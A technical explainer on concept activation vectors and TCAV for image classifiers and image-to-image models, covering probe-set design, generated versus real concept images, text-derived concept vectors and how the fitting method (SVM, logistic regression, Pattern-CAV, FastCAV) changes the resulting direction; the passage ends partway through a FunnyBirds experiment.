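# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers and image-to-image models

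## Image classifiers, image converters and explanation by concepts

Concept-based explanation methods test which recognisable properties of an image a neural network's output depends on. A concept is a property that a person can name and show in examples, such as a striped texture or impressionist brushwork. The methods treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers and measure how the output changes when those numbers move in that direction. They became widely known through work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Researchers have since applied the methods to models that produce pictures, where it is harder to decide what counts as a response.

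Zebras are a good example for both image classifiers and image converters. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked how far a classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, trained a model that turns a photograph of a horse into a photograph of a zebra. The classifier receives stripes in its input, whereas the converter has to add them to its output. Both networks may represent "striped" internally, and finding that representation requires examining the computation between input and output.

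### From pixels to logits

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. A classifier passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to them and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If "zebra" has a logit of 8 and "horse" a logit of 5, and there are no other classes, their probabilities are about 95% and 5%.

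We can split the network in two at some layer $l$. The lower part turns an image $x$ into an activation $f_l(x)$, a list of $m$ numbers. The upper part, $h_{l,k}$, turns that activation into the logit for class $k$. Kim and colleagues use this notation. The split lets a researcher change the activation without changing the image and see how the logit changes.

The effect of a small alteration can be calculated from the gradient, the list of rates at which a function's output changes as each of its inputs changes. For the pixel at position $(a,b)$, the rate is $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$, which is how fast the logit for class $k$ rises as that pixel's value rises and the others stay fixed. Standard software computes the rates for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network. It can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the activation at layer $l$, which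 gives $m$ rates, one for each number in the activation. When several of these numbers change together, the logit's rate of change along that direction is the sum of each number's rate times the direction's component in that coordinate. For example, if the activation has two numbers and the gradient is (3, −1), a step in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the logit at a rate of 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. This rate holds only for a very small step from one particular image's activation, and a large step may have a quite different effect.

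Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, the $m$ numbers that a layer produces for an image locate that image in a space of $m$ dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much to add to or subtract from each number. If images with stripes tend to lie on one side of the space and images without them on the other, then some direction leads from the plain images towards the striped ones. Kim and colleagues call a direction of this kind, fitted to examples, a concept activation vector (CAV).

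Researchers have looked for concepts such as stripes both in directions and in single internal units. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of the field, divides methods into those that explain single units and those that explain whole layers. It cites work showing that a weighted combination of units represents a concept better than any one unit does. This supports the use of directions, though it is far from a guarantee that they work. Kim and colleagues concede that a translation from a network's numbers into human concepts may miss part of what the network computes and will not cover every concept people have.

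### Where a saliency map stops

The older way to explain an image classifier works with pixels. A saliency map assigns each pixel of an image a degree of importance. The simplest version takes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the pixels and displays its magnitude as brightness. For a photograph of a zebra, the map might be brightest along the animal's flank.

This gives a location, but the flank contains the stripes, the high contrast between black and white, the texture of short hair and the curve of a horse-like body. All of these occupy the same pixels, so a map of pixels cannot separate them. A person who looks at the map will probably read it as "stripes" without noticing that this is their own interpretation.

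Kim and colleagues make two further criticisms of saliency maps. First, each map describes one picture, so users have to compare maps by hand to draw a conclusion about a class. If the ears are brighter in one cat picture than in another, it is unclear how important ears are to the class "cat". Second, users cannot choose which concepts a map picks up. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of the trained network, which is a reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible. When they showed people saliency maps, the viewers did little better than chance at telling which of two cues a network relied on.

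The concept-based alternative tests whether a chosen concept, such as stripes, mattered to a class, such as "zebra". The researcher supplies pictures of the concept and measures how the zebra logit responds to it, for one image or for the whole class. The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") summarizes the class-wide result in one number. This kind of test covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

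### Models that turn one image into another

An image-to-image model converts one picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph, a photograph into a painting, or a horse into a zebra. Most such models have an encoder, which condenses the input into internal activations, and a decoder, which builds the output from them. *pix2pix*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, gives the sizes for one small converter. The encoder takes an image of 256 × 256 × 3 numbers, almost 200,000 in total, and halves the height and width of the grid at each layer. This produces activations of 128 × 128 × 64, then 64 × 64 × 128, and so on down to 1 × 1 × 512, which is only 512 numbers. The decoder then enlarges the grid until the output is 256 × 256 × 3.

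The model in that tutorial comes from *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016). It learns from pairs of images, such as a drawing of a façade's layout and a photograph of the same façade. Training combines two objectives. The first penalises the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the true photograph, which on its own gives blurry pictures because it favours an average of many plausible answers. The second uses another network, the discriminator, which receives the input together with either the true photograph or the generated one and scores whether the pair is real. Training adjusts the converter's weights to raise the score of its own output. When Isola and colleagues withheld the input from the discriminator and dropped the pixel penalty, the converter produced nearly the same picture for every input. They also added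 skip connections, which copy each encoder layer's activation to the matching decoder layer, so that details such as the position of edges do not have to pass through the network's narrow middle. To test the effect, they generated street scenes from label maps and ran a separate recognition network on the results. It labelled 55% of pixels correctly with skip connections and 29% without. The model gave decent results after training on only 400 façade images.

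Zhu and colleagues' CycleGAN learns to convert images between two classes without paired examples, such as pictures of the same animal in the same pose as a horse and as a zebra. For this task it used 939 horse pictures and 1,177 zebra pictures. It trains two converters at once, $G$ from horse to zebra and $F$ from zebra to horse, each with its own discriminator. The discriminators alone would allow $G$ to turn any horse into any convincing zebra, so a cycle-consistency loss penalises the difference between the original image $x$ and $F(G(x))$, the result of converting it to a zebra and back. The same method learned to render photographs in the style of Monet from 1,073 of his paintings. Changes of colour and texture often worked, but changes of shape mostly did not. When trained to turn dogs into cats, the model barely altered them. It also failed on a horse with a rider, which Zhu and colleagues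 put down to the absence of riders in the training classes. When converting Monet's paintings to photographs, it often turned daytime scenes into sunsets, because nothing in the original training objective ruled this out, until they added a penalty to preserve colour. This is a reason to test a converter for changes in concepts other than the one it is supposed to add.

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. In the common "latent" version, an encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$. Training mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to give $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ falls as the noise level $t$ rises, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise, removes it over many steps and passes the result through a decoder.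 SDEdit, an early editing method, adds some noise to an existing picture and then removes it under the guidance of a new caption. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) trains a denoiser that takes the original picture and a written instruction as extra inputs at every step. For its 454,445 training examples, a language model wrote the instructions and edited captions, and an image generator produced the before and after pictures. Users can adjust how closely the result keeps to the original picture and how closely it follows the instruction.

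### What does the converting in 2026

CycleGAN and the paired model, pix2pix, are outdated but still useful because they are small and produce their output in one pass. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, date the dominance of diffusion models in editing to 2022. Since 2023, by their account, researchers have also built editors that generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and hybrids that combine the two approaches. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) likewise describes diffusion as the dominant approach to high-fidelity editing. The horse-to-zebra example that CycleGAN made famous is still in use, and Zang and colleagues explain how to score an edit with a horse caption and a zebra caption.

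The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current open system with three parts. A multimodal language model turns the user's input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained together, compresses images by a factor of 16 in each dimension and later turns the result back into pixels. A diffusion transformer sits between them. It is a denoiser that handles text and image as one sequence of tokens, where each token is a list of numbers for a word fragment or a patch of the picture. The same model generates pictures from text and edits existing ones. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) has a similar layout and skips the image encoder when the user supplies no picture.

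The original picture can enter an editor of this kind by two routes. In the previous generation of the Qwen system, described in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the language model's representation of the picture helped the editor follow instructions, while the autoencoder's representation helped preserve the picture's structure. *AttnRouter* (2026) reports that a related editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, has 60 successive blocks and processes 8,192 image tokens for an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, half for the picture under construction and half for the original. The denoiser runs again at each step. Naming a layer is enough to specify where to look in pix2pix, but for a diffusion editor one also has to name the denoising step and the tokens. A concept direction that works at one step may not work at another.

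Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using these models. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) reports 3 to 5 seconds for an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. But OpenAI's system is closed, and researchers need to read a model's activations to fit a direction to them, so in practice outside researchers can run these tests only on open models.

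### Present in the activations, or used by the model

It is easy to confuse whether a concept is present in a model's activations with whether the model uses it. The concept of stripes is present if one could tell from the activations whether the picture has stripes, and the model uses it if changing that part of the activations would change the output.

Presence is easier to test. A researcher trains a simple classifier, often called a probe, to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of other pictures, then checks it on pictures held back from training. Kim and colleagues did this layer by layer and found that probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects and people improved towards the later layers. This fits the usual view that early layers respond to simple features and later layers combine them.

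A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. Lee and colleagues note that the probe is trained separately from the network, so it may exploit a correlation that plays no part in the network's own computation. Suppose many zebra photographs contain dry grass. A probe might detect grass at some layer with high accuracy even though removing the grass would not change the zebra logit. Isola and colleagues found a real case of available but unused information. They fed their converter random noise alongside the input picture, hoping for more varied results, but the trained converter ignored the noise.

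Conversely, a model may use a concept even if a probe finds no trace of it at one layer, because the information can reach the output by another path. In pix2pix, the exact position of an edge could be missing from the 512 numbers in the middle of the network and still shape the output through a skip connection. A negative result therefore applies only to the layer tested, and even there a linear probe can miss information that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

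To test whether a model uses a concept, one has to move the activations and observe the output, or take the gradient, which predicts the effect of a very small move. This is straightforward for the classifier, because the zebra logit is a single number. The horse-to-zebra converter instead outputs 196,608 pixel values, all of which may change at once, and the gradient has to be taken of a single number. One therefore has to choose a readout, a single number computed from the generated picture, such as a score for how striped it is. Whether the converter is found to use the concept will depend partly on that choice.

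## Defining a concept with example images

A readout specifies what to measure at the output, but the analyst also needs a direction for the concept. To find one, the analyst collects a probe set made up of images that show the concept, called positive examples, and comparison images that do not, then records the activation each image produces at the chosen layer. Nobody writes down a definition of a concept such as "striped", so in practice the word means whatever distinguishes the positive examples from the comparison images. Carelessly chosen images can therefore produce a precise score for the wrong concept.

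### Textures, objects and styles

For a texture, the positive examples should share the pattern and as little else as possible. Striped shirts, awnings and wallpaper specify stripes better than photographs of zebras, which also share four legs, a mane and often dry grass. The Describable Textures Dataset contains photographs sorted under words such as "cracked" and "honeycombed". Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, took 13 concepts from it, with 120 images each. They also took 100 images of each of ten materials, such as metal and foliage, from the Flickr Material Database, which shows each material in varied lighting and surroundings. For objects, they used ten categories from ImageNet, the labelled collection on which many classifiers are trained, with 50 images each. They used image search to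 find 100 images for each of another eight concepts, such as "sphere" and "leopard print". In total, they used 41 concepts and 3,860 images.

Ordinary photographs usually contain several concepts. Broden, a large dataset of labelled concepts, covers 1,197 of them in 63,305 images, and one image may carry several labels. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, kept only the images with a single labelled concept, and for each concept picked an equal number of comparison images at random from the others. This left 17,746 images and 468 concepts. Such filtering removes only labelled overlaps. Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, crop each image to the region where the concept is strongest. They give the example of "underwater" and "blue", which are hard to tell apart from full images because most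 underwater scenes are blue. Cropping should help to separate an insect from the leaf it sits on, but probably helps less with water that is blue throughout.

Example images of an artistic style should vary in subject but share the same style, the reverse of the arrangement for an object. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) lists image-generator prompts that do this. The positive prompts describe a harbour, a country road, a wheat field, a garden terrace and a riverside village, all in the style of Vincent van Gogh. The negative prompts include a quiet street in the style of Maurice de Vlaminck and another in the style of Chaïm Soutine. The two sets still differ in subject as well as style, with wheat fields and harbours in the positive prompts and streets in the negative ones.

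Real paintings are available from WikiArt, an online catalogue that volunteers help maintain. *Unsupervised Learning of Artistic Styles with Archetypal Style Analysis* (2018) used 95,997 artworks from it and notes that some styles are much better represented than others. The paper also used 1,154 paintings and drawings catalogued as van Gogh's, with dates from 1858 to 1926. Van Gogh died in 1890, so some of those records must be wrong, which is a good reason to look through a painter's folder before using it.

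All this takes time and judgement. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) calls labelled concept images costly and subjective.

### What the comparison images contribute

A CAV depends on the comparison images as much as on the positive examples, though analysts often use random photographs for comparison without much thought. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) therefore describes a CAV as a relative vector, from the comparison concept to the target concept.

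Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, put this into statistical terms. They treat the CAV as a random vector, because a fresh draw of example images would give a somewhat different direction. For the simplest kind of CAV, the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the comparison images, they derive its mean and covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{1}{n_{+}}\Sigma_{+}+\frac{1}{n_{-}}\Sigma_{-}$$

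Here $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the true average activations for concept and comparison images, $\Sigma_{+}$ and $\Sigma_{-}$ describe how widely each group's activations spread around their average, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of images in each group.

When the CAV is calculated by subtracting the mean activation of the comparison images from that of the positive examples, the choice of comparison images changes the meaning of the concept. Suppose a layer has two numbers, the first of which rises when a picture shows cloth and the second when it shows stripes. The striped examples happen to be mostly shirts, with an average activation of (5, 4). Random photographs average (1, 1), so the CAV is (4, 3), which points more towards cloth than towards stripes. If the analyst instead compares the striped shirts with plain shirts, which average (5, 1), the CAV is (0, 3) and no longer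 includes cloth. Comparison images that match the positive examples in everything except the concept therefore give a narrower direction, though matched sets are harder to find than random ones.

Noise is another common choice of comparison. Schnoor and colleagues used it with ResNet-18, a small classifier, and the concept "blue". They projected the activations of held-out images onto the CAV, and the projections closely followed the distributions that their theory predicted. By the same formula, though, this CAV contains every average difference between blue images and noise, not only blueness. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept data "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked its influence.

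The covariance formula can help decide how many images to collect. If both groups have a variance of 1 in some coordinate, using 50 images of each kind gives the CAV a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 in that coordinate. Using 1,000 comparison images instead lowers this to 0.021, but adding more cannot lower it below 0.02, because the 50 concept images still contribute 1/50. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) finds that the variance is inversely proportional to the effective sample size for several realistic ways of computing a CAV. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studied concepts such as "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" and also found that using more random images makes the CAV less variable. The TCAV score computed from the CAV does not always become less variable, because of how the score counts images.

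A larger sample also does not shift the mean. A thousand beach photographs give a more repeatable CAV than fifty, but the vector still points away from beaches. It therefore helps to check what a CAV has captured. Kim and colleagues did this by starting from a random image and altering it step by step to maximise its response to a CAV. Their vectors for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that reflected those concepts. A viewer might notice an unwanted feature in such a pattern if it is one that people can recognise.

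### Generated images in place of photographs

An image generator can supply example images for almost any concept that has a name. In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) wrote a descriptive prompt for each concept, generated images from it, discarded faulty ones using a model that compares images with text, and computed a CAV from the rest. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, to compare this CAV with one computed from real photographs. They concluded that the approach works, particularly for simpler concepts such as textures.

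Astolfi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, tested newer generators on their 41 concepts and got less encouraging results. They generated 200 images per concept with each of Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. They used one prompt for all textures and another for all objects, changing only the concept's name. They computed the CAVs from the activations of four classifiers. The average similarity between CAVs from generated images and CAVs from real images was 0.541 for Flux, 0.539 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.588 for Stable Diffusion, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

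These averages are inflated because both vectors start from the average of the same comparison images, which makes them partly alike whatever the concepts are. If the averages of three image sets are equally far apart, the vectors from one of them to the other two have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. In the 2025 study, vectors from different sets of real photographs were much more alike, with a similarity of 0.94 for "honeycombed" and 0.89, which counted as low, for "newspaper".

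The table gives similarities for nine concepts. The first four columns of figures come from *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* and the last three from *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. "SD" stands for Stable Diffusion, a family of open generators. The two studies used different set-ups, so small differences between their figures mean little.

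| Concept | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, fine-tuned | SD XL 1.0 | SD XL Turbo | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Waffled | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Cloister | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Chequered | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Striped | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
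| Spotted | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Glass | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Cast iron | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Fin | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

"Fin" and "cast iron" do poorly with every generator. "Glass" and "grass" scored below 0.5 with all three newer generators, and "plastic" fell to 0.25 with GPT-Image-1. One possible reason is that a single word is too ambiguous, since "fin" could produce a shark, a goldfish or a diver's foot. Textures tend to do better than objects, but not consistently. Cloisters are among the best results, while "striped", the standard example in this field, is mediocre with most generators. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few real images raised "striped" from 0.48 to 0.92 and "pen" from 0.32 to 0.93. However, it barely changed the score for "cast iron", and it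 requires some of the photographs that the method is meant to replace.

Generated pictures of a concept also resemble one another too much. Astolfi and colleagues split each concept's images into pairs of separate subsets, computed a CAV from each subset and compared the two. At every subset size, the CAVs from generated images were more similar to each other than those from photographs were. This similarity more likely reflects a lack of variety in the images than reliable CAVs, because the CAVs from generated images match those from photographs poorly.

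These differences also affect the explanations. Astolfi and colleagues used Visual-TCAV, a later method that measures the size of a concept's influence, to score each concept's contribution to a related class. The contribution of "striped" to "zebra" was 0.195 with real concept images, 0.111 with images from Flux and 0.033 with images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The contribution of "spotted" to "dalmatian" was 0.171 with real images and at most 0.032 with generated ones, so an analyst who had only generated images would have concluded that spots hardly matter to the dalmatian class.

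Astolfi and colleagues also used GPT-Image-1 as an image-to-image model to edit the class images. They instructed it to remove the concept completely and otherwise keep each picture as similar as possible. From a photograph of a golf ball, for example, the model removed the grass, the plastic or the ball's roundness. When they scored the concept again on the edited pictures, the score fell by an average of 0.031 with CAVs from real photographs and by 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated images. Part of this gap may arise because many of the generated concepts started with lower scores and had less room to fall.

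To check that the edits worked, they compared each fall in the real-image score with the fall in the classifier's probability for the class. Larger falls in one tended to accompany larger falls in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.656. This is reasonable evidence that the edits removed something the classifier used, but weaker evidence that they removed only the named concept, because an edit that damaged the rest of the picture could also lower both numbers.

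### Concept vectors from text

Another way to avoid collecting pictures is to describe the concept in words. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has one encoder for images and another for text, and the two map matching images and texts to nearby vectors in a shared space. A phrase such as "red food" therefore has a vector in CLIP. The difficulty is connecting that vector to the activations of a different network.

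In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) use a single linear layer to convert a classifier's activations into CLIP's vector space. Using ImageNet images, they fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that minimise the average of $\|W f_l(x)+b-g(x)\|^2$, where $f_l(x)$ is the classifier's activation and $g(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. To represent a concept, they insert its name into several stock phrases, such as "a photo of", and average the resulting text vectors. Any image's converted activation can then be compared with any text. They fit the layer once per classifier, and each further concept requires only a phrase. As a test, they predicted 28 labelled attributes of images without training on the labels. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*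 (2025) reuses the same kind of linear layer.

The method assumes that a linear map can match the two networks' spaces. Moayeri and colleagues found that it does so surprisingly well for many models, and they kept the map linear to change the content of the activations as little as possible. But the comparison takes place in CLIP's space, and a sensitivity test needs a direction in the classifier's own layer. A map from CLIP's space to the classifier's would supply one. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), the longer paper on the method, reports that this works less well, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most of the models studied.

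LG-CAV, the method of Huang and colleagues, produces a vector in the classifier's own space. It takes a pool $R$ of 1,000 unlabelled images, half of which CLIP rates as close to the concept's description and half as far from it. It then looks for the vector $v$ whose cosine similarity with the classifier's activations best reproduces CLIP's ratings:

$$\min_{v}\;\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\bigl(\cos(v,f_l(x))-\tilde{s}(x)\bigr)^2$$

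Here $\tilde{s}(x)$ is CLIP's rating of image $x$, rescaled because similarities in the two networks have different averages and spreads. Huang and colleagues measured how accurately the vectors separated held-out Broden images with a concept from those without it. For ResNet-18, CAVs from ten positive and ten comparison images reached 68.9%. Adding CLIP's raw ratings lowered this to 67.2%. Adding rescaled ratings instead raised it to 74.9%, and two further refinements brought it to 77.5%. All these vectors also used the twenty labelled images, so the figures measure how much text can add to a small probe set, not how well text works alone.

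Both methods also depend on how well CLIP represents the phrase. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who use CLIP for the opposite task of finding words for a vector, note that their results suffer when CLIP performs poorly. Even on ten everyday categories that CLIP classifies with 96% accuracy, their method described the vector for "frog" as "mating". If a vector from text separates images badly, the classifier may lack the concept, or CLIP may have matched the pictures to the phrase poorly. Using a small set of real photographs is still the obvious way to find out which.

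## Fitting a direction to the examples

The analyst passes the probe set through the fixed network and records the activations at the chosen layer. These form two clouds, one from the positive examples and one from the comparison images. To reduce them to a single direction, the analyst can fit a boundary between the clouds and take the direction perpendicular to it, or take the direction from the centre of the comparison cloud to the centre of the positive cloud. The two directions are usually similar, but they can lead to different conclusions about what the model uses.

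### The boundary between the two groups

Kim and colleagues derived the direction from the boundary of a linear classifier. In the convolutional networks they studied, a layer's activation is a grid with many numbers, called channels, at each position. They flattened this grid into one list, which for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, would have 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers. The linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, giving $v\cdot a+b$ for an activation $a$. If the total is positive, it predicts that the image shows the concept. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The list of weights $v$ is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points towards the concept side. The CAV is $v$ divided by its length.

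The usual ways to choose the weights are a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. Let $a_i$ be the activation of image $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 for a positive example and −1 for a comparison image. An SVM minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max\bigl(0,\;1-t_i(v\cdot a_i+b)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert$$

An image adds nothing to the sum if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The last term penalises large weights, which favours a boundary with a wide gap on either side, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression converts $v\cdot a_i+b$ into a probability that image $i$ shows the concept, then chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable. This amounts to minimising

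$$\sum_{i}\log\bigl(1+e^{-t_i(v\cdot a_i+b)}\bigr)$$

A layer usually outputs far more numbers than the probe set has images, so many boundaries fit equally well. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regressions to ResNet50 activations for 148 concepts, mostly with 50 positive and 50 comparison images each. For every concept, the classifier separated its training images perfectly. When the separation is perfect and large weights aren't penalised, no finite solution is best, because lengthening the weight vector keeps making the correct labels more probable. Different optimisation programs increase the weights along different paths and can return noticeably different CAVs from the same images.

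### Subtracting the averages

The difference between the two groups' average activations, which served above to show how comparison images affect a CAV, avoids this problem because it requires no optimisation. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call it the Pattern-CAV and derive it by reversing the classifier's task. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict each number in the activation from the label. With labels of 1 for concept images and 0 for comparison images, ordinary linear regression gives

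$$v_{\text{pat}}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}$$

where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ now stand for the averages of the collected activations. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, also credit this vector to work by Martin and Weller from 2019. It is still in use: *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing saliency maps of concepts, adopts it on the grounds that Martin and Weller found it more robust to perturbations than an SVM.

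Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, start instead from the average of all the images together, $\mu_{\text{all}}$, and point from there to the concept images:

$$v_{\text{fast}}\;\propto\;\mu_{+}-\mu_{\text{all}}=\frac{n_{-}}{n_{+}+n_{-}}\,(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$$

The right-hand side shows that this vector is the Pattern-CAV multiplied by a positive number, so the two are identical once scaled to length 1. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to compute CAVs, confirmed this by finding the same scores for both in every test.

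FastCAV's main contribution is therefore the evidence about speed. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues timed it against an SVM on eight image models, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones. It was 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. At the layer before ResNet50's output, fitting one vector took 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8. For EVA-02-L/14, a larger model with over a million numbers at that layer, it took 6.1 seconds instead of 252. This matters because a concept test may require hundreds of vectors, each fitted against a different set of random images.

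The faster vectors were about as accurate as the SVM vectors at telling concept images from random ones, and they changed less when the random images changed. Averaged over layers and concepts, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the model, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. For 2.8% of the vectors, the two methods differed in accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. At one layer of ViT-B/16, for example, the SVM reached 95% accuracy for a concept and FastCAV only 55%, but FastCAV was the better method in more than half of these cases.

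### When the best boundary points the wrong way

An angle of even 30 degrees between the CAV and the concept's direction can change the result of a sensitivity test. The two directions can differ because the classifier's weights both pick up the concept and cancel anything else that blurs the difference between the groups. The cancelling weights become part of the CAV even though they have nothing to do with the concept.

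A layer with only two numbers is enough to show this. The first number rises by 1 when a picture contains stripes, but it also rises with the amount of foliage in the background. The second number responds only to foliage. Foliage is equally common in both groups of images, so the difference between their averages is $(1,0)$. Within each group, the numbers vary with the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

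The diagonal entries are the variances of the two numbers. The 1 off the diagonal is their covariance, which is positive because both numbers respond to foliage and so tend to rise together.

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups with the same covariance, takes the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$. Here that is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

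This direction is 45 degrees away from the difference of the averages. It separates the groups better because subtracting the second number from the first removes the effect of the foliage. The averages are still 1 apart, but the variance within each group falls from 2 to 1. If the activations follow a normal distribution, accuracy rises from about 64% to 69%.

Suppose a class's logit equals the second number, so it depends only on foliage. Adding stripes to a picture moves its activation along $(1,0)$ and leaves the logit unchanged. The discriminant, $(1,-1)$, detects stripes well, but moving along it also removes foliage, which lowers the logit. An analyst who used it as the CAV would wrongly conclude that stripes count against the class.

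The two directions coincide if the covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the numbers vary equally and independently. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues need this assumption to show that FastCAV matches Fisher's discriminant, and they concede that it probably does not hold in practice. They link FastCAV to SVMs through an older result that an SVM is equivalent to Fisher's discriminant computed only on the images that determine the boundary. In the networks they examined, most of the images determined the boundary.

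Pahde and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with logistic regression and, given enough images, with an SVM that separates the groups perfectly. If two weight vectors keep the groups' averages equally far apart, both methods tend to produce the one along which the activations vary less, even if it points away from the concept. They also show that the fitted direction depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying one number in every image's activation by ten multiplies the concept's effect on that number by ten, and the difference of averages for that number grows equally, but the weight from an unpenalised logistic regression becomes ten times smaller. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces this problem for classifiers, but analysts often skip that step.

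In a simulation with two numbers, Pahde and colleagues built a model whose output did not depend on the concept, then rotated the direction of the background noise. The sensitivity they measured with the Pattern-CAV stayed at zero for every angle, while the sensitivity they measured with the SVM varied with the angle of the noise.

### Birds defined by a single part

Tests on real networks require knowing which concepts the networks use. To ensure this, Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They created ten classes, each defined by one coloured part. Four classes had yellow beaks of different shapes, and the other six had one of two wing shapes in red, green or blue. The other parts varied randomly between pictures, so a network could recognise a class only by its defining part. They trained VGG16,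 ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks using 500 training images and 100 test images per class.

For each class, they fitted a CAV to the defining part at the last convolutional layer. They then calculated the TCAV score, the share of the class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the class's output. A score of 0.5 would suggest that the part made no consistent difference, but the experiment was designed so that it did. They therefore reported how far the scores were from 0.5, a distance that can be at most 0.5.

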